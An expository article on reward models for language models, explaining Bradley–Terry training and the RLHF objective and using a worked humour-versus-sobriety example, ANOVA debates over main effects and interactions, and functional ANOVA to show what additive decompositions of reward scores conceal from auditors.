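# Main Effects and Interactions in Reward Models, and What Additive Decompositions Hide

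## Reward models, main effects and interactions

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number that estimates how good the response is. Developers use these scores in place of human judgement when they train a language model or choose among its outputs. The score is usually written r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the response.

People who audit reward models would like to separate a score into parts. One part might depend only on the response, such as a bonus for length or politeness that applies whatever the prompt. Statisticians use the term *main effect* for the part of a score that depends on one input alone, after averaging over the other inputs in some stated way. An *interaction* is the part that no sum of main effects reproduces, because the effect of one input depends on another. For example, the same joke can suit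 one conversation and ruin another. It is not obvious that auditors are justified in treating the main effect of the response as a description of the model's values.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models are built from language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method, in which developers add a small linear layer, the "head", that turns the network's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into one number. The network takes the prompt and response as one continuous text. This design doesn't score the response separately from its fit with the prompt, so anyone who wants both scores has to separate them afterwards.

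The training data are mostly comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The annotator need not be human: Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, describes a widespread variant in which another language model does the judging, because human labels are expensive. To turn choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for paired comparisons. It makes the probability of preferring one response a function of the difference between the two scores:

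P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The difference inside the brackets is the *reward gap*. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 6 means 99.8%. Training adjusts the network so as to make the annotators' actual choices probable, by minimising the loss

L = −log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) )

averaged over all the pairs. A pair that the network already orders correctly by a gap of 6 adds almost nothing to the loss (about 0.002), while a pair that it orders wrongly by 2 adds about 2.1, so the wrongly ordered pairs do most of the work. Only gaps between responses to the same prompt enter the formula, which leaves any amount added to all the scores for one prompt undetermined. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out, such an amount never changes the ranking within a prompt, though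 it can matter to a developer who filters a dataset across many prompts.

The formula rests on fairly strong assumptions, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) list in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*: every response has a fixed true utility given its prompt, each annotator perceives that utility with some personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases towards two responses follows a logistic distribution. They also stress that the data are sparse, since a chatbot in a ranking may play tens of thousands of matches, while a response in reward modelling is typically compared with only one other, once. The network therefore has to predict scores from features of the text, and nearly every score it later gives is an extrapolation. A slide in RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* adds that preferences depend on context and framing and have many dimensions, "squashed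 into one number".

### How the scores shape a language model

The simplest use of a trained reward model is best-of-N sampling: the language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the more ambitious use, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty keeps the result from drifting too far from the starting model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal outcome of this process as a formula:

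π_new(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp( β r(x, y) ) / Z(x).

Here π_base(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, the constant β sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another cancels Z(x) and shows that training multiplies the odds between the two responses by exp(β × reward gap). The change in odds for a user's prompt therefore depends on the reward gap for that prompt, not on an average of gaps over other people's prompts.

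### Why an auditor wants a short list

A language model trained in this way learns whatever the reward model rewards, including things nobody meant it to reward. For this reason, Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, calls the reward model the most safety-critical component of the process. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found evidence of this problem in ten openly available reward models. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models with similar training ranked the tokens markedly differently, and words for some identity groups ranked systematically low, possibly as a side effect of training against harmful content.

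An auditor can't read a few hundred thousand scores for every prompt, so a short list of what earns or loses points would be useful to compare with what the developer meant to reward. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, give the example of an imaginary response whose high score is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length. This breakdown makes the problem obvious and suggests roughly how to fix it. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, criticise ordinary preference training for combining many considerations into one aggregate judgement, which makes it hard to know what is driving the reward or to change one part of it.

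A list short enough to read, with entries like "length: plus", "flattery: plus" and "humour: minus", tends to leave out the prompts because there are endlessly many. For some reward models, this may lose less than one would expect. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the prompts in two training datasets with other prompts drawn at random and found that one reward model's reward gaps still centred on their original values. A list of response effects might describe that model tolerably well on those data. Such a list is less adequate where the prompt matters, as a small invented example shows.

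### The four-cell example

Take two prompts and two responses. One prompt is a casual request and the other is a message about a bereavement. One response is humorous and the other is sober. The reward model gives these scores:

| | Humorous reply | Sober reply | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual request | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Bereavement | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Any such table can be written as

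r(x, y) = m + a(x) + b(y) + g(x, y),

where m is the overall average, a(x) is the main effect of the prompt, b(y) is the main effect of the response, and g(x, y) is the interaction. With equal weight on all four cells, m is (4 + 2 − 2 + 4) / 4 = 2. The casual request averages 3, which is 1 above m, and the bereavement message averages 1, which is 1 below, so the prompt effects are +1 and −1. The humorous reply averages 1 and the sober reply 3, so the response effects are −1 and +1. The interaction is whatever remains in each cell after subtracting the rest. For the humorous reply to the casual request it is 4 − 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, and the other cells follow in the same way:

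| Cell | m | a(x) | b(y) | g(x, y) | Score | Score without g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, humorous | 2 | +1 | −1 | +2 | 4 | 2 |
| Casual, sober | 2 | +1 | +1 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| Bereavement, humorous | 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Bereavement, sober | 2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | 4 | 2 |

An auditor who keeps only the response effects, −1 for humorous and +1 for sober, will report that the model scores sober responses 2 points higher than humorous ones. That is the correct average over the two prompts, but it describes neither of them well. The reward gap, sober minus humorous, is 2 − 4 = −2 for the casual request, so the reported figure has the wrong sign there. For the bereavement, the gap is 4 − (−2) = +6, three times the reported figure.

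Suppose a second reward model had exactly the scores in the last column of the table. Its main effects would match the first model's, so an audit by main effects would not distinguish them. Suppose also that a language model were trained on each, with β = 1 and a starting model equally likely to give either reply. With the first reward model, the trained model would answer the casual request soberly about 12% of the time and the bereavement message soberly 99.8% of the time. With the second, it would answer soberly 88% of the time in both conversations, so roughly one grieving user in eight would get a joke.

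In this example the interaction is also the largest part of the table, with an average squared size of 4, compared with 1 for each main effect. Most people would want a reward model to have this interaction, because whether a joke is appropriate depends on the prompt. It would be odd to treat it as a residue separate from the model's "real" values.

Real reward models show a similar pattern. Christian and colleagues (2026) put 54 questions with one-word answers to ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. Half the questions asked for something like the greatest thing ever, and half for something like the worst. The researchers compared how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency ("success", "skills") or with communion ("love", "friends"). On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based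 models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative questions, both differences reversed. This is what one would expect if the models differ in their values, since a model that scores "love" highly as the greatest thing should score it poorly as the worst. Averaging over the two kinds of question would cancel much of the finding, because the evidence about values lies in the interaction between base model and question type.

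In the same study, by contrast, words related to authority ranked higher in the Llama-based models for both positive and negative questions. This difference is hard to read as an attitude to authority, because the same words rise as answers to both "the greatest thing" and "the worst thing". An auditor looking for main effects would still pick it out, because it persists when the prompt changes. The difference may reflect only how readily each family of models produces those words.

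### Three claims that go by the name "additive"

Papers on reward models often use sums, but they don't all add the same things. Readers can easily mistake support for one kind of additivity for support for another.

*Additivity over prompt and response* is the claim that g(x, y) is zero everywhere, so that swapping one response for another changes the score by the same amount under every prompt. The four-cell example violates it. Additivity is a much stronger claim than that a reward can be written as a sum of two parts. Mao and colleagues write the reward as a "prompt-free" part (the *context-free part*), which depends on the response alone, plus a "prompt-related" part (the *context-dependent part*), which may depend on both. Since the context-dependent part can be any function of prompt and response, every reward model can be written this way, and this is no evidence that interactions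 are small.

*Additivity over attributes* is the claim that the reward is a weighted sum of scores for separate qualities, such as accuracy, warmth or caution. Gaebler and colleagues built a reward this way by turning a published statement of how an AI model should behave into 329 rubric items and fitting weights to the 89 that varied usefully in their experiments. The weights are the same for all prompts, but an item's score can depend on the prompt. To score sycophancy, for instance, the grader compares the response with fresh responses to an altered prompt that leaves out the user's opinion, because agreement with a user may be sincere. The four-cell scores can also be written as a weighted sum. Each reply gets +1 or −1 for sobriety, with weight 1, and +1 or −1 for whether its tone suits the occasion, with weight 2. Adding 3 for the casual request or 1 for the bereavement then gives all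 four scores exactly. This sum still contains the interaction, within the item about tone.

An interaction can also come from weights that depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues' reward model, ArmoRM, predicts scores on 19 attributes and combines them with weights that a second small network computes from the prompt, so safety can count more when a request is risky and less in a mathematics problem. Additivity over prompt and response also does not imply additivity over attributes. A reward model could ignore the prompt and still give credit for citations only in accurate answers, which is an interaction between two attributes of the response.

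*Additivity over components* concerns the inside of the network. In the usual architecture, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the head takes a weighted sum of the final total. Nadaf therefore writes any single score as a constant plus contributions from the initial representation of the text and from each sublayer. This sum is exact whatever the model has learned. But each layer computes its contribution from the prompt and response together, so each of the four cells would have its own list of contributions, and the differences between the lists need not follow any rule about prompts or responses. Nadaf also warns against reading a contribution as a cause. Removing a component can change the score by an amount quite different from what the component added, because the outputs of other components change too.

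Additivity over prompt and response is the sense that matters most to an auditor who wants to separate the reward a response gets by itself from the reward it gets in context. Without further conditions, this split is not unique. We could assign the sober reply 10 context-free points and the humorous reply none, adjust the context-dependent part to compensate, and still recover all four scores. The example used equal-weight averages to fix one split, but weighting the two prompts differently would have given different main effects. Even a unique split may not be meaningful for an audit. The figure of 2 in favour of sobriety is exact and reproducible, but it does not match the reward gap under either prompt.

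## The statistical dispute over reading main effects when interactions exist

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether a factor's main effect means anything when that factor also interacts with another. Most of their examples are experiments with two *factors*, such as a drug and a type of therapy, each at a few levels. They analyze these experiments with the analysis of variance (ANOVA), which divides the variation in a table of measurements among the main effects and the interaction. In the four-cell example, the factors are the prompt and the response.

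### The marginality principle

Nelder (1977), in *A Reformulation of Linear Models*, began with an algebraic point about what a model with interactions already includes. A table of two prompts and two responses has four values that can vary freely. If the values depend only on the response, both rows are the same and two numbers describe the table, but this is a special case of the four-number table. Adding a response effect to a model that already gives each cell its own value therefore can't improve the fit.

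Nelder called the main effects *marginal* to the interaction, meaning that the space of possible main effects lies inside the space of the interaction. This holds whatever data the analyst collects, whereas a different sample of people could reduce the overlap between, say, height and weight as predictors of health.

The order of fitting therefore matters. If the response is fitted first, the interaction describes what is left over, but if the interaction is fitted first, nothing remains for the response to explain, and the response's *sum of squares* (the amount of variation it accounts for) is zero. Nelder noticed that BMDX64, a popular program of the time, nevertheless printed nonzero values. The program had imposed constraints on the interaction, such as requiring its entries to sum to zero along every row and column. Such constraints shrink the interaction and leave some variation for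 a main effect to explain. The equal-weight averages in the four-cell example had the same effect.

In *Simple orthogonal block structures, nesting and marginality*, Bailey (2015) explains Nelder's view by counting dimensions. With n levels of one factor and m of the other, the full table has nm free numbers. Dropping the interaction reduces this to n + m − 1, which is a drop from four to three in a 2 × 2 table. Setting one factor's main effect to zero while leaving the interaction unrestricted leaves all nm, because the interaction can still reproduce every table.

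The *marginality principle* is a practical rule based on this algebra. *Analysing interactions of fitted models* (De Rosario Martínez, 2024) states it as the rule that analysts should not interpret or test the main effects of factors whose interaction is not zero. The rule needs a further premise, because an analyst can always make "no main effect" a definite hypothesis by adding the constraint. That hypothesis would be true, for instance, if sobriety lost 4 points under one prompt and gained 4 under the other. Nelder answered that models with a real interaction and average effects of zero are "of no practical interest". This is a reasonable judgement about hypotheses, since the gaps would cancel exactly only by coincidence, but it has less force against someone who wants to estimate the average and doesn't care whether it is exactly zero.

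### Type III sums of squares

If every cell of an experiment holds the same number of observations, the usual methods give the same sum of squares for a main effect. With unequal numbers they diverge, and the makers of SAS, a statistical software package, numbered the alternatives. Type I takes the terms in a stated order and credits each with what it adds to those before it. Type II assesses each main effect after the other main effects but leaves out the interaction. Type III assesses each term after all the others, including any interaction that contains it, and so relies on the kind of constraint that Nelder rejected. For the response in a two-by-two table, the Type III hypothesis is

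½ [ μ(casual, sober) + μ(bereavement, sober) ] = ½ [ μ(casual, humorous) + μ(bereavement, humorous) ],

where μ is the true mean of a cell.

The choice between Type II and Type III tests can change the sign of the estimated main effect. Suppose an auditor draws ten prompts from a log, nine casual and one about a bereavement, and scores a sober and a humorous reply to each, with all the scores matching the four-cell table. The estimate underlying a Type II test puts sobriety 1.2 points below humour, because casual prompts supply nine tenths of the data. The estimate underlying a Type III test gives both kinds of prompt equal weight and puts sobriety 2 points above humour.

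Bill Venables, an Australian statistician, was the best-known opponent of Type III tests. In *Type III sums of squares* (Venables, 2001), a message to a mailing list for users of the statistical language R, he argued that there is only one type of sum of squares. Each is a squared distance between the best fits of a larger and a smaller model, and the numbering hides which models are being compared. He granted that an analyst can test an average main effect in the presence of an interaction, but compared this to testing whether a regression line crosses the axis at zero, which an analyst "almost never" wants to do. Interactions are messy to explain, and he complained that Type III tables let analysts indulge an "intellectually lazy whim" to skip them. An auditor who wants a short list of the features that raise a reward model's score faces the same temptation.

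Gary McClelland later defended Type III tests on the same list as one legitimate kind of conditional test. He also warned that when a regression includes an interaction, the coefficient the software reports for one factor is its effect where the other factor's code equals zero. If an analyst codes the casual request as 0 and the bereavement as 1, the coefficient for sobriety in the four-cell example is −2. Swapping the codes makes it +6, and using −1 and +1 makes it +2. All three regressions fit the table perfectly. McClelland advised never using the phrase "main effect". Venables (2008), in *a kinder view of Type III SS*, replied more calmly than before that the analyst must state both the hypothesis under test and the larger model assumed to be true. He added that much of the earlier hostility came from resentment at SAS for making its terminology an industry standard.

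### The case for testing main effects anyway

Unequal cell sizes often arise by accident, for instance when patients drop out of a trial, and it would be odd if the accident changed the question the analysis answers. *Equivalence of Orthogonal and Nonorthogonal Analysis of Variance* (Overall, Spiegel and Cohen, 1975) turned this idea into the criterion that an analysis of unequal data should estimate the same quantities and test the same hypotheses as it would in a balanced experiment with the same factors.

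Overall, Spiegel and a co-author took a small table with three observations in every cell and duplicated the observations in some cells, which changed the counts but not the cell means. The estimated main effects stayed exactly the same when they kept the interaction in the model and coded the factors so that effects sum to zero, but changed when they left the interaction out. Overall and Spiegel had previously recommended leaving it out, and the three now accepted that method only where an analyst can assume in advance that no interaction exists. They claimed only that the unchanged estimates let someone who didn't generate the data recover the main effects without bias, provided that they use the same constraints as the person who did. They also agreed with Henry Scheffé's 1959 textbook that tests of main effects are valid whatever the interactions, though possibly hard to interpret.

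Cramer and Appelbaum (1980), in *Nonorthogonal Analysis of Variance*, accepted the criterion but denied that it favoured any method. The models do not depend on the number of observations per cell, so comparing the same two models tests the same hypothesis whether cell sizes are equal or unequal. Cramer and Appelbaum also objected that duplicating observations violates ANOVA's assumption of independence.

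They preferred to choose by precision. If the interaction is absent or small, estimating it wastes data. In the design that Overall and colleagues used, leaving the interaction out cut the variance of the estimated mean in a sparsely filled cell from 0.33 to about 0.15, with the error variance set to 1. Smith and Cribbie (2017), reviewing the debate for psychologists, similarly recommend Type II tests because they have the most statistical power when there is no interaction. This argument is less useful to an auditor of a reward model. The model normally returns the same score every time, and the auditor can fill every cell, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts and responses.

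Cramer and Appelbaum's more useful contribution for an auditor was to separate two ideas that share a name. They kept *main effect* for an effect that is the same at every level of the other factor, and used *marginal effect* for an average over those levels. The two coincide only when there is no interaction. In these terms, the 2-point advantage of sobriety in the four-cell example is a marginal effect, and the response has no main effect. Cramer and Appelbaum doubted that marginal effects are of much interest, even in a balanced experiment. They argued that an analyst who does want one should choose weights to suit the problem, and they saw no particular reason to make the weights equal.

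Rolf Turner defended the average more warmly in the message that prompted Venables's 2001 reply. He was responding to the claim that every way of assigning a sum of squares to a main effect is wrong when an interaction is present. He wrote that the hypothesis that two levels do not differ on average is well defined and perfectly comprehensible, though the experimenter may not care about it. Anyone who does care would probably want to weight each level of the other factor by how common it is in the population. This seems right, and it changes the question from whether averages are legitimate to which population an auditor has in mind.

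### How the answer depends on the mix of prompts

If a share p of the prompts is casual and the rest concern a bereavement, the average reward gap in favour of sobriety is

p × (−2) + (1 − p) × 6 = 6 − 8p.

| Share of casual prompts | Average gap for sobriety |
|---|---|
| 0 | +6 |
| 1/2 | +2 |
| 3/4 | 0 |
| 9/10 | −1.2 |
| 1 | −2 |

The reward model is the same in every row, but an auditor who samples an ordinary chat log might conclude that it penalises sobriety, while one who samples messages to a bereavement charity would conclude that it rewards it. If a reward model instead gave sobriety 2 extra points under both prompts, the formula would be 2p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 for any mix. Cramer and Appelbaum made the same comparison with invented cell means. In their table with an interaction, the difference between two averages was 0, −10 or 10 depending on the weights, and in their table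 without one it was always 20. An easy check is therefore to run an audit on two different mixes of prompts. If the averages differ by more than sampling error, there is an interaction.

*Some Things You Learn Aren't So* (Rosnow and Rosenthal, 1995) advises psychologists to weight by the number of observations if those numbers reflect the population, and to weight equally if the numbers are an accident of sampling or if there is doubt. But equal weighting depends on how the analyst defines the categories. If an auditor splits "casual request" into requests for recipes and requests for film suggestions, and both behave like the original, equal weighting gives casual prompts a share of two thirds. The average falls from 2 to about 0.67, although no score has changed. Functional ANOVA, which extends these tables to functions of any inputs, has to include a choice of weights in its constraints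 for the same reason.

The weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest individual gaps. If sobriety gained points under every prompt, the weights would affect the size of its average advantage but not its sign.

The average is the right quantity for some questions. Suppose a company has 1,000 humorous replies on file, 900 of them to casual requests, and wants to know how the total reward would change if it replaced them all with sober ones. The answer is 1,000 × (−1.2), a loss of 1,200 points. Experiments that vary one attribute of a response, such as its length, usually report this kind of average. But it doesn't predict the result of training a language model on the reward, because training doesn't make a blanket replacement like the company's.

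### Simple effects or residuals

Analysts who agree that an interaction matters still disagree about how to describe it. They can report *simple effects*, the effects of one factor at each level of the other. For sobriety in the four-cell example, these are −2 and +6. Or they can subtract the main effects and report the residuals, g(x, y), where the corresponding gaps are −4 and +4.

De Rosario Martínez traces the dispute to 1970, when the psychologists Leonard Marascuilo and Joel Levin accused researchers who used simple effects of making a "Type IV error", which means correctly rejecting a hypothesis but then misinterpreting the result. A test for an interaction uses only the residuals, whereas simple effects mix the residuals with the main effects. Rosnow and Rosenthal (1991), in *If you're Looking at the Cell Means*, agreed that cell means are usually the most interesting results but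 denied that they show the interaction by itself. Their 1995 article cites a survey of 551 psychological researchers, about a third of whom got a question on this point wrong.

The same article uses an invented therapy study. Female patients score +2 with a female therapist and 0 with a male one, while male patients score −1 with either. After subtracting the main effects, Rosnow and Rosenthal describe the advantage of a female therapist as +1 for female patients and −1 for male patients. This correctly describes the residuals, but it can lead readers to conclude that male patients do better with male therapists, when their scores are the same with either.

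Petty, Fabrigar and colleagues (1996), in *Understanding Data When Interactions Are Present or Hypothesized*, warned that interpreting residuals can lead to nonsensical conclusions. They advised researchers to choose an approach by considering the variables and the relevant theories. De Rosario Martínez shows how badly residuals can mislead, using hypothetical data on treatments for fear of blood. In the control group, the average fear response falls slightly, from 50.2 on the placebo to 47.9 on the highest dose of medication. In one therapy group, it falls from 49.9 to 19.0. Because the medication works so much better elsewhere, the control group's residuals rise from −6.2 to +6.9, and a reader who saw only the residuals might conclude that the medication increases fear.

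Another advantage of simple effects for an auditor is that they don't depend on weights. Residuals do, because they are what remains after subtracting a weighted average. If nine in ten prompts are casual, the residual gaps for sobriety become −0.8 and +7.2 instead of −4 and +4, while the simple effects are still −2 and +6. The difference between the two gaps is 8 for both residuals and simple effects under either weighting, so an auditor can use it as a single number for the strength of the interaction.

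### Interactions that a change of scale removes

An interaction can also depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose a reward model gives humorous and sober replies 1 and 2 points under one prompt, and 4 and 8 under another. The gaps are 1 and 4, so style and prompt interact. In base-2 logarithms, the scores are 0 and 1 under the first prompt and 2 and 3 under the second. Both gaps are now 1, so the interaction disappears. Statisticians call such an interaction *removable*.

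*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) showed that the dependence of interactions on the measurement scale was a serious problem for memory research. Experimenters measure the probability of a correct answer, but their theories concern an unobserved quantity, such as the quality of the stored information. Loftus took a hypothetical result in which performance declined faster in one condition than in another and converted it into "quality" using four different increasing curves. Two of the curves preserved the interaction, one removed it and one reversed it. An experimenter who doesn't know which curve is correct therefore can't conclude that forgetting is faster in either condition.

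Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, found the same problem even when the measurement itself is sound. In one of their hypothetical studies, runners register for a race either early or late and train either alone or with a friend. Early registration adds two training runs a week and a friend adds one, but each extra run shortens the finishing time by less. Late registrants finish in 30 minutes alone and 25 with a friend, while early registrants finish in 23 and 22. A friend seems to help late registrants five times as much, although the effects on the amount of training are purely additive.

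An increasing change of scale can't remove a *crossing* interaction, in which the order of one factor's levels depends on the level of the other, so that lines drawn through the cell means meet or cross. Such a change can stretch or shrink a gap, but it can't change the sign. In the four-cell example, the gap for sobriety is negative for the casual request and positive for the bereavement on every such scale. Additivity requires the two gaps to be equal, so no such scale can make the table additive. But if each factor always moves the score in the same direction, some increasing change of scale will make a two-by-two table additive.

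Both factors need to be checked, because an interaction can reverse the effect of one and not the other. Turner (2008), in *factorial design*, gives a table with means of 1 and 2 at the first level of factor A, and −1 and −2 at the second. Moving from the second level of A to the first raises the mean by 2 or by 4, depending on B. Moving from the first level of B to the second raises the mean by 1 at the first level of A and lowers it by 1 at the second. No change of scale removes this interaction, but the average effect of A has the same sign however the levels of B are weighted. The sign of the average effect of B depends on how the levels of A are weighted.

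Loftus treated main effects as safe from changes of scale. Garcia-Marques and colleagues disagree, and show that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two table is always ambiguous. A small change to the four-cell example demonstrates this. Lower the sober reply's score for the bereavement from 4 to 3.9, which makes the response effect the smallest. Sober replies now average 2.95 and humorous ones 1. Then add 10 to any score of 4 or more and leave the rest alone. All four cells keep their order, but humorous replies now average 6 and lead by about 3 points. (With the original scores, the tie between the two 4s rules this out.)

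How the developer uses the scores determines whether an auditor should worry about scale. Best-of-N sampling uses only the ranking of responses to a single prompt, so the size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect which response wins. Reinforcement learning does use the size of the gaps. With β = 1, gaps of 1 and 4 multiply the odds of the sober reply by about 2.7 and 55, so an interaction that a logarithm would remove still makes a large difference to the trained model.

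### Which disagreements are mathematical

Little of the dispute is about mathematics. Venables accepted that analysts can test an average main effect alongside an interaction. Cramer and Appelbaum accepted that their opponents' tests were valid tests of some hypothesis, and Overall and colleagues accepted that their estimates depend on the constraints. The argument over whether one method is better for unequal data largely disappears once each side states which two models it is comparing. The dispute over Loftus's assumption about main effects is mathematical, though, because a counterexample settles it.

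The lasting disagreement is about which questions are worth asking, and an auditor cannot settle that with a theorem. An auditor cannot say whether a reward model favours sober replies until somebody specifies the prompts. A weighted average shows whether last month's replies would have scored higher if they had all been sober. How a language model trained on these scores will answer a bereaved user depends on the gap of +6 for that prompt, whatever the average over the other prompts.

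## When functional ANOVA gives a unique decomposition

Without further conditions, the scores in the four-cell table don't determine how many points belong to the response alone. In the sum r(x, y) = m + a(x) + b(y) + g(x, y), an auditor can add any function h(y) to b(y) and subtract it from g(x, y) without changing any score. If h is −1 for the sober reply and +1 for the humorous one, the 2-point main effect of sobriety moves into the interaction.

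*Neural Decomposition* (Märtens and Yau, 2020) shows that neural networks have the same freedom. A network that takes both inputs can set its first-layer weights on one of them to zero and then compute anything that a network of the same design can compute from the other input alone. If a developer trains one network for b and another for g and adds their outputs, prediction accuracy doesn't determine which network learns an effect of the response alone.

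*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) uses two logical operations to illustrate the confusion this can cause. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, and OR gives 1 if at least one of them is. Subtracting main effects with equal weights leaves a chequerboard of +0.25 and −0.25 in both cases, with the signs reversed, although AND and OR look like two different kinds of interaction.

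*Functional ANOVA* removes the freedom to choose among decompositions by restricting what each component may contain. The method goes back to a 1948 paper by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. It works for any number of inputs, but two are enough to show how.

### Independent prompts and responses

Suppose that prompts and responses are independent in the reference distribution, so that the weight of a pair is P(x) × P(y). Functional ANOVA then requires every component to average to zero over each of its own inputs:

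- Σₓ P(x) a(x) = 0 and Σᵧ P(y) b(y) = 0;
- Σₓ P(x) g(x, y) = 0 for every response y;
- Σᵧ P(y) g(x, y) = 0 for every prompt x.

These constraints determine all the components. Averaging r over all pairs removes a, b and g, which leaves m. Averaging over prompts while holding the response fixed removes a and g, which leaves m + b(y). Averaging over responses leaves m + a(x) in the same way. Hence

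m = Σₓ Σᵧ P(x) P(y) r(x, y)

a(x) = Σᵧ P(y) r(x, y) − m

b(y) = Σₓ P(x) r(x, y) − m

g(x, y) = r(x, y) − m − a(x) − b(y).

Moving a function h(y) from g to b no longer works, because the average of g over prompts would become −h(y) instead of zero.

The constraints also make the components *orthogonal*, which means that the product of any two of them averages to zero. For b and g, the average of b(y)g(x, y) over prompts is b(y) times the average of g(x, y), which is zero for every response. For a and b, independence makes the average of the product equal to the product of the averages, which is again zero. All the cross terms therefore drop out of the variance:

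Var(r) = average of a² + average of b² + average of g².

In the four-cell example with equal weights, this is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The prompt accounts for a sixth of the variance, the response for a sixth and the interaction for two thirds. Engineers call these shares Sobol indices and use them to find which inputs contribute most to the variation in a model's output (Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur, 2011, *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*). Since a(x) cancels from every reward gap, an auditor who cares only about the choice between responses could leave out the prompt's share. The interaction then accounts for four fifths of the remaining variance.

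The shares, like the averages, depend on the reference distribution. If three-quarters of the prompts are casual, the prompt, response and interaction terms are 0.75, 0 and 3, so the response's share is zero and the interaction's is 80%.

### Dependent prompts and responses

Prompts and responses are seldom independent in practice, because people and language models tailor their responses to the prompt. In the example, suppose the two prompts are equally common and a share q of the pairs is *matched*, meaning that the casual request gets the humorous reply or the bereavement gets the sober one. The other pairs are mismatched. Each reply appears in half of the pairs for any q, and the inputs are independent when q = 0.5.

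The formula for b(y) averages over prompts, and the obvious choice is the prompts that accompany each reply. Humorous replies then average 4q − 2(1 − q) and sober replies average 4q + 2(1 − q), so the difference is 4(1 − q).

| Matched share q | Mean score, humorous | Mean score, sober | Difference, 4(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
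| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The reward model and the mix of prompts are the same in every row. The advantage of sober replies shrinks because a growing share of humorous replies goes to people who want them, so the figure combines the effect of the reply with the effect of matching it to a suitable prompt.

Averages of this kind can mislead even when there is no interaction. Iwasawa and Matsumori (2024), in *Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function*, consider the function x₁ + x₂, where x₁ = U, x₂ = U + V, and U and V are independent standard normal variables. When x₁ rises by 1, x₂ also rises by 1 on average, so this method gives x₁ a main effect of 2x₁. By the same reasoning, x₂ gets a main effect of 1.5x₂, which leaves −x₁ − 0.5x₂ as the supposed interaction.

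In 2007 the statistician Giles Hooker proposed a version of functional ANOVA for dependent inputs that avoids this. Each component must be orthogonal, under the actual joint distribution, to every function of a proper subset of its inputs (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, 2026). This condition is called *hierarchical orthogonality*. For a reward model, a and b must average to zero, and g must average to zero both over the prompts that accompany each response and over the responses that accompany each prompt. But a and b need not be orthogonal to each other. For x₁ + x₂, the components are x₁ and x₂, with no interaction.

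In the four-cell example, hierarchical orthogonality makes the interaction 4(1 − q) in both matched cells and −4q in both mismatched ones. Subtracting it from the scores leaves an additive table in which sobriety is worth 2 points for every q strictly between 0 and 1. Hooker's main effect therefore equals the 4(1 − q) in the table above only at q = 0.5. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in general, the formulas with conditional averages give the hierarchically orthogonal components only when the inputs are independent.

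Hooker's response effect stays at 2 because the example is symmetric. In any two-by-two table, the effect is a weighted average of the reward gaps under the two prompts, here −2 and +6. Each prompt's weight is the product of its two cell weights divided by their sum. Here that is q(1 − q)/2 for both prompts, so the average is 2. In a less symmetric table, a prompt that almost always gets the same reply would have very little weight, however common the prompt was.

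Because a and b can now be correlated, the variance shares must include their covariance. At q = 0.75, a and b each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is −0.5, since the casual request adds a point and usually comes with the reply that loses one. The interaction has a variance of 3, so the total is 1 + 1 + 2 × (−0.5) + 3 = 4. Chastaing and colleagues add the covariance to each input's own variance, which gives the prompt and the response an eighth of the total each and the interaction three quarters. A share calculated this way can be negative, so it is no longer a simple proportion of the total.

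### Purification, step by step

Lengerich and colleagues devised an algorithm, *purification*, that computes Hooker's components for any function that is constant within the cells of a table, such as a decision tree's output. It starts from any decomposition of the scores into main effects and interactions. It subtracts each row's weighted average from that row of the interaction table and adds it to the row's main effect, then does the same for the columns, and repeats both steps until all the averages are zero. No step changes the total for any cell.

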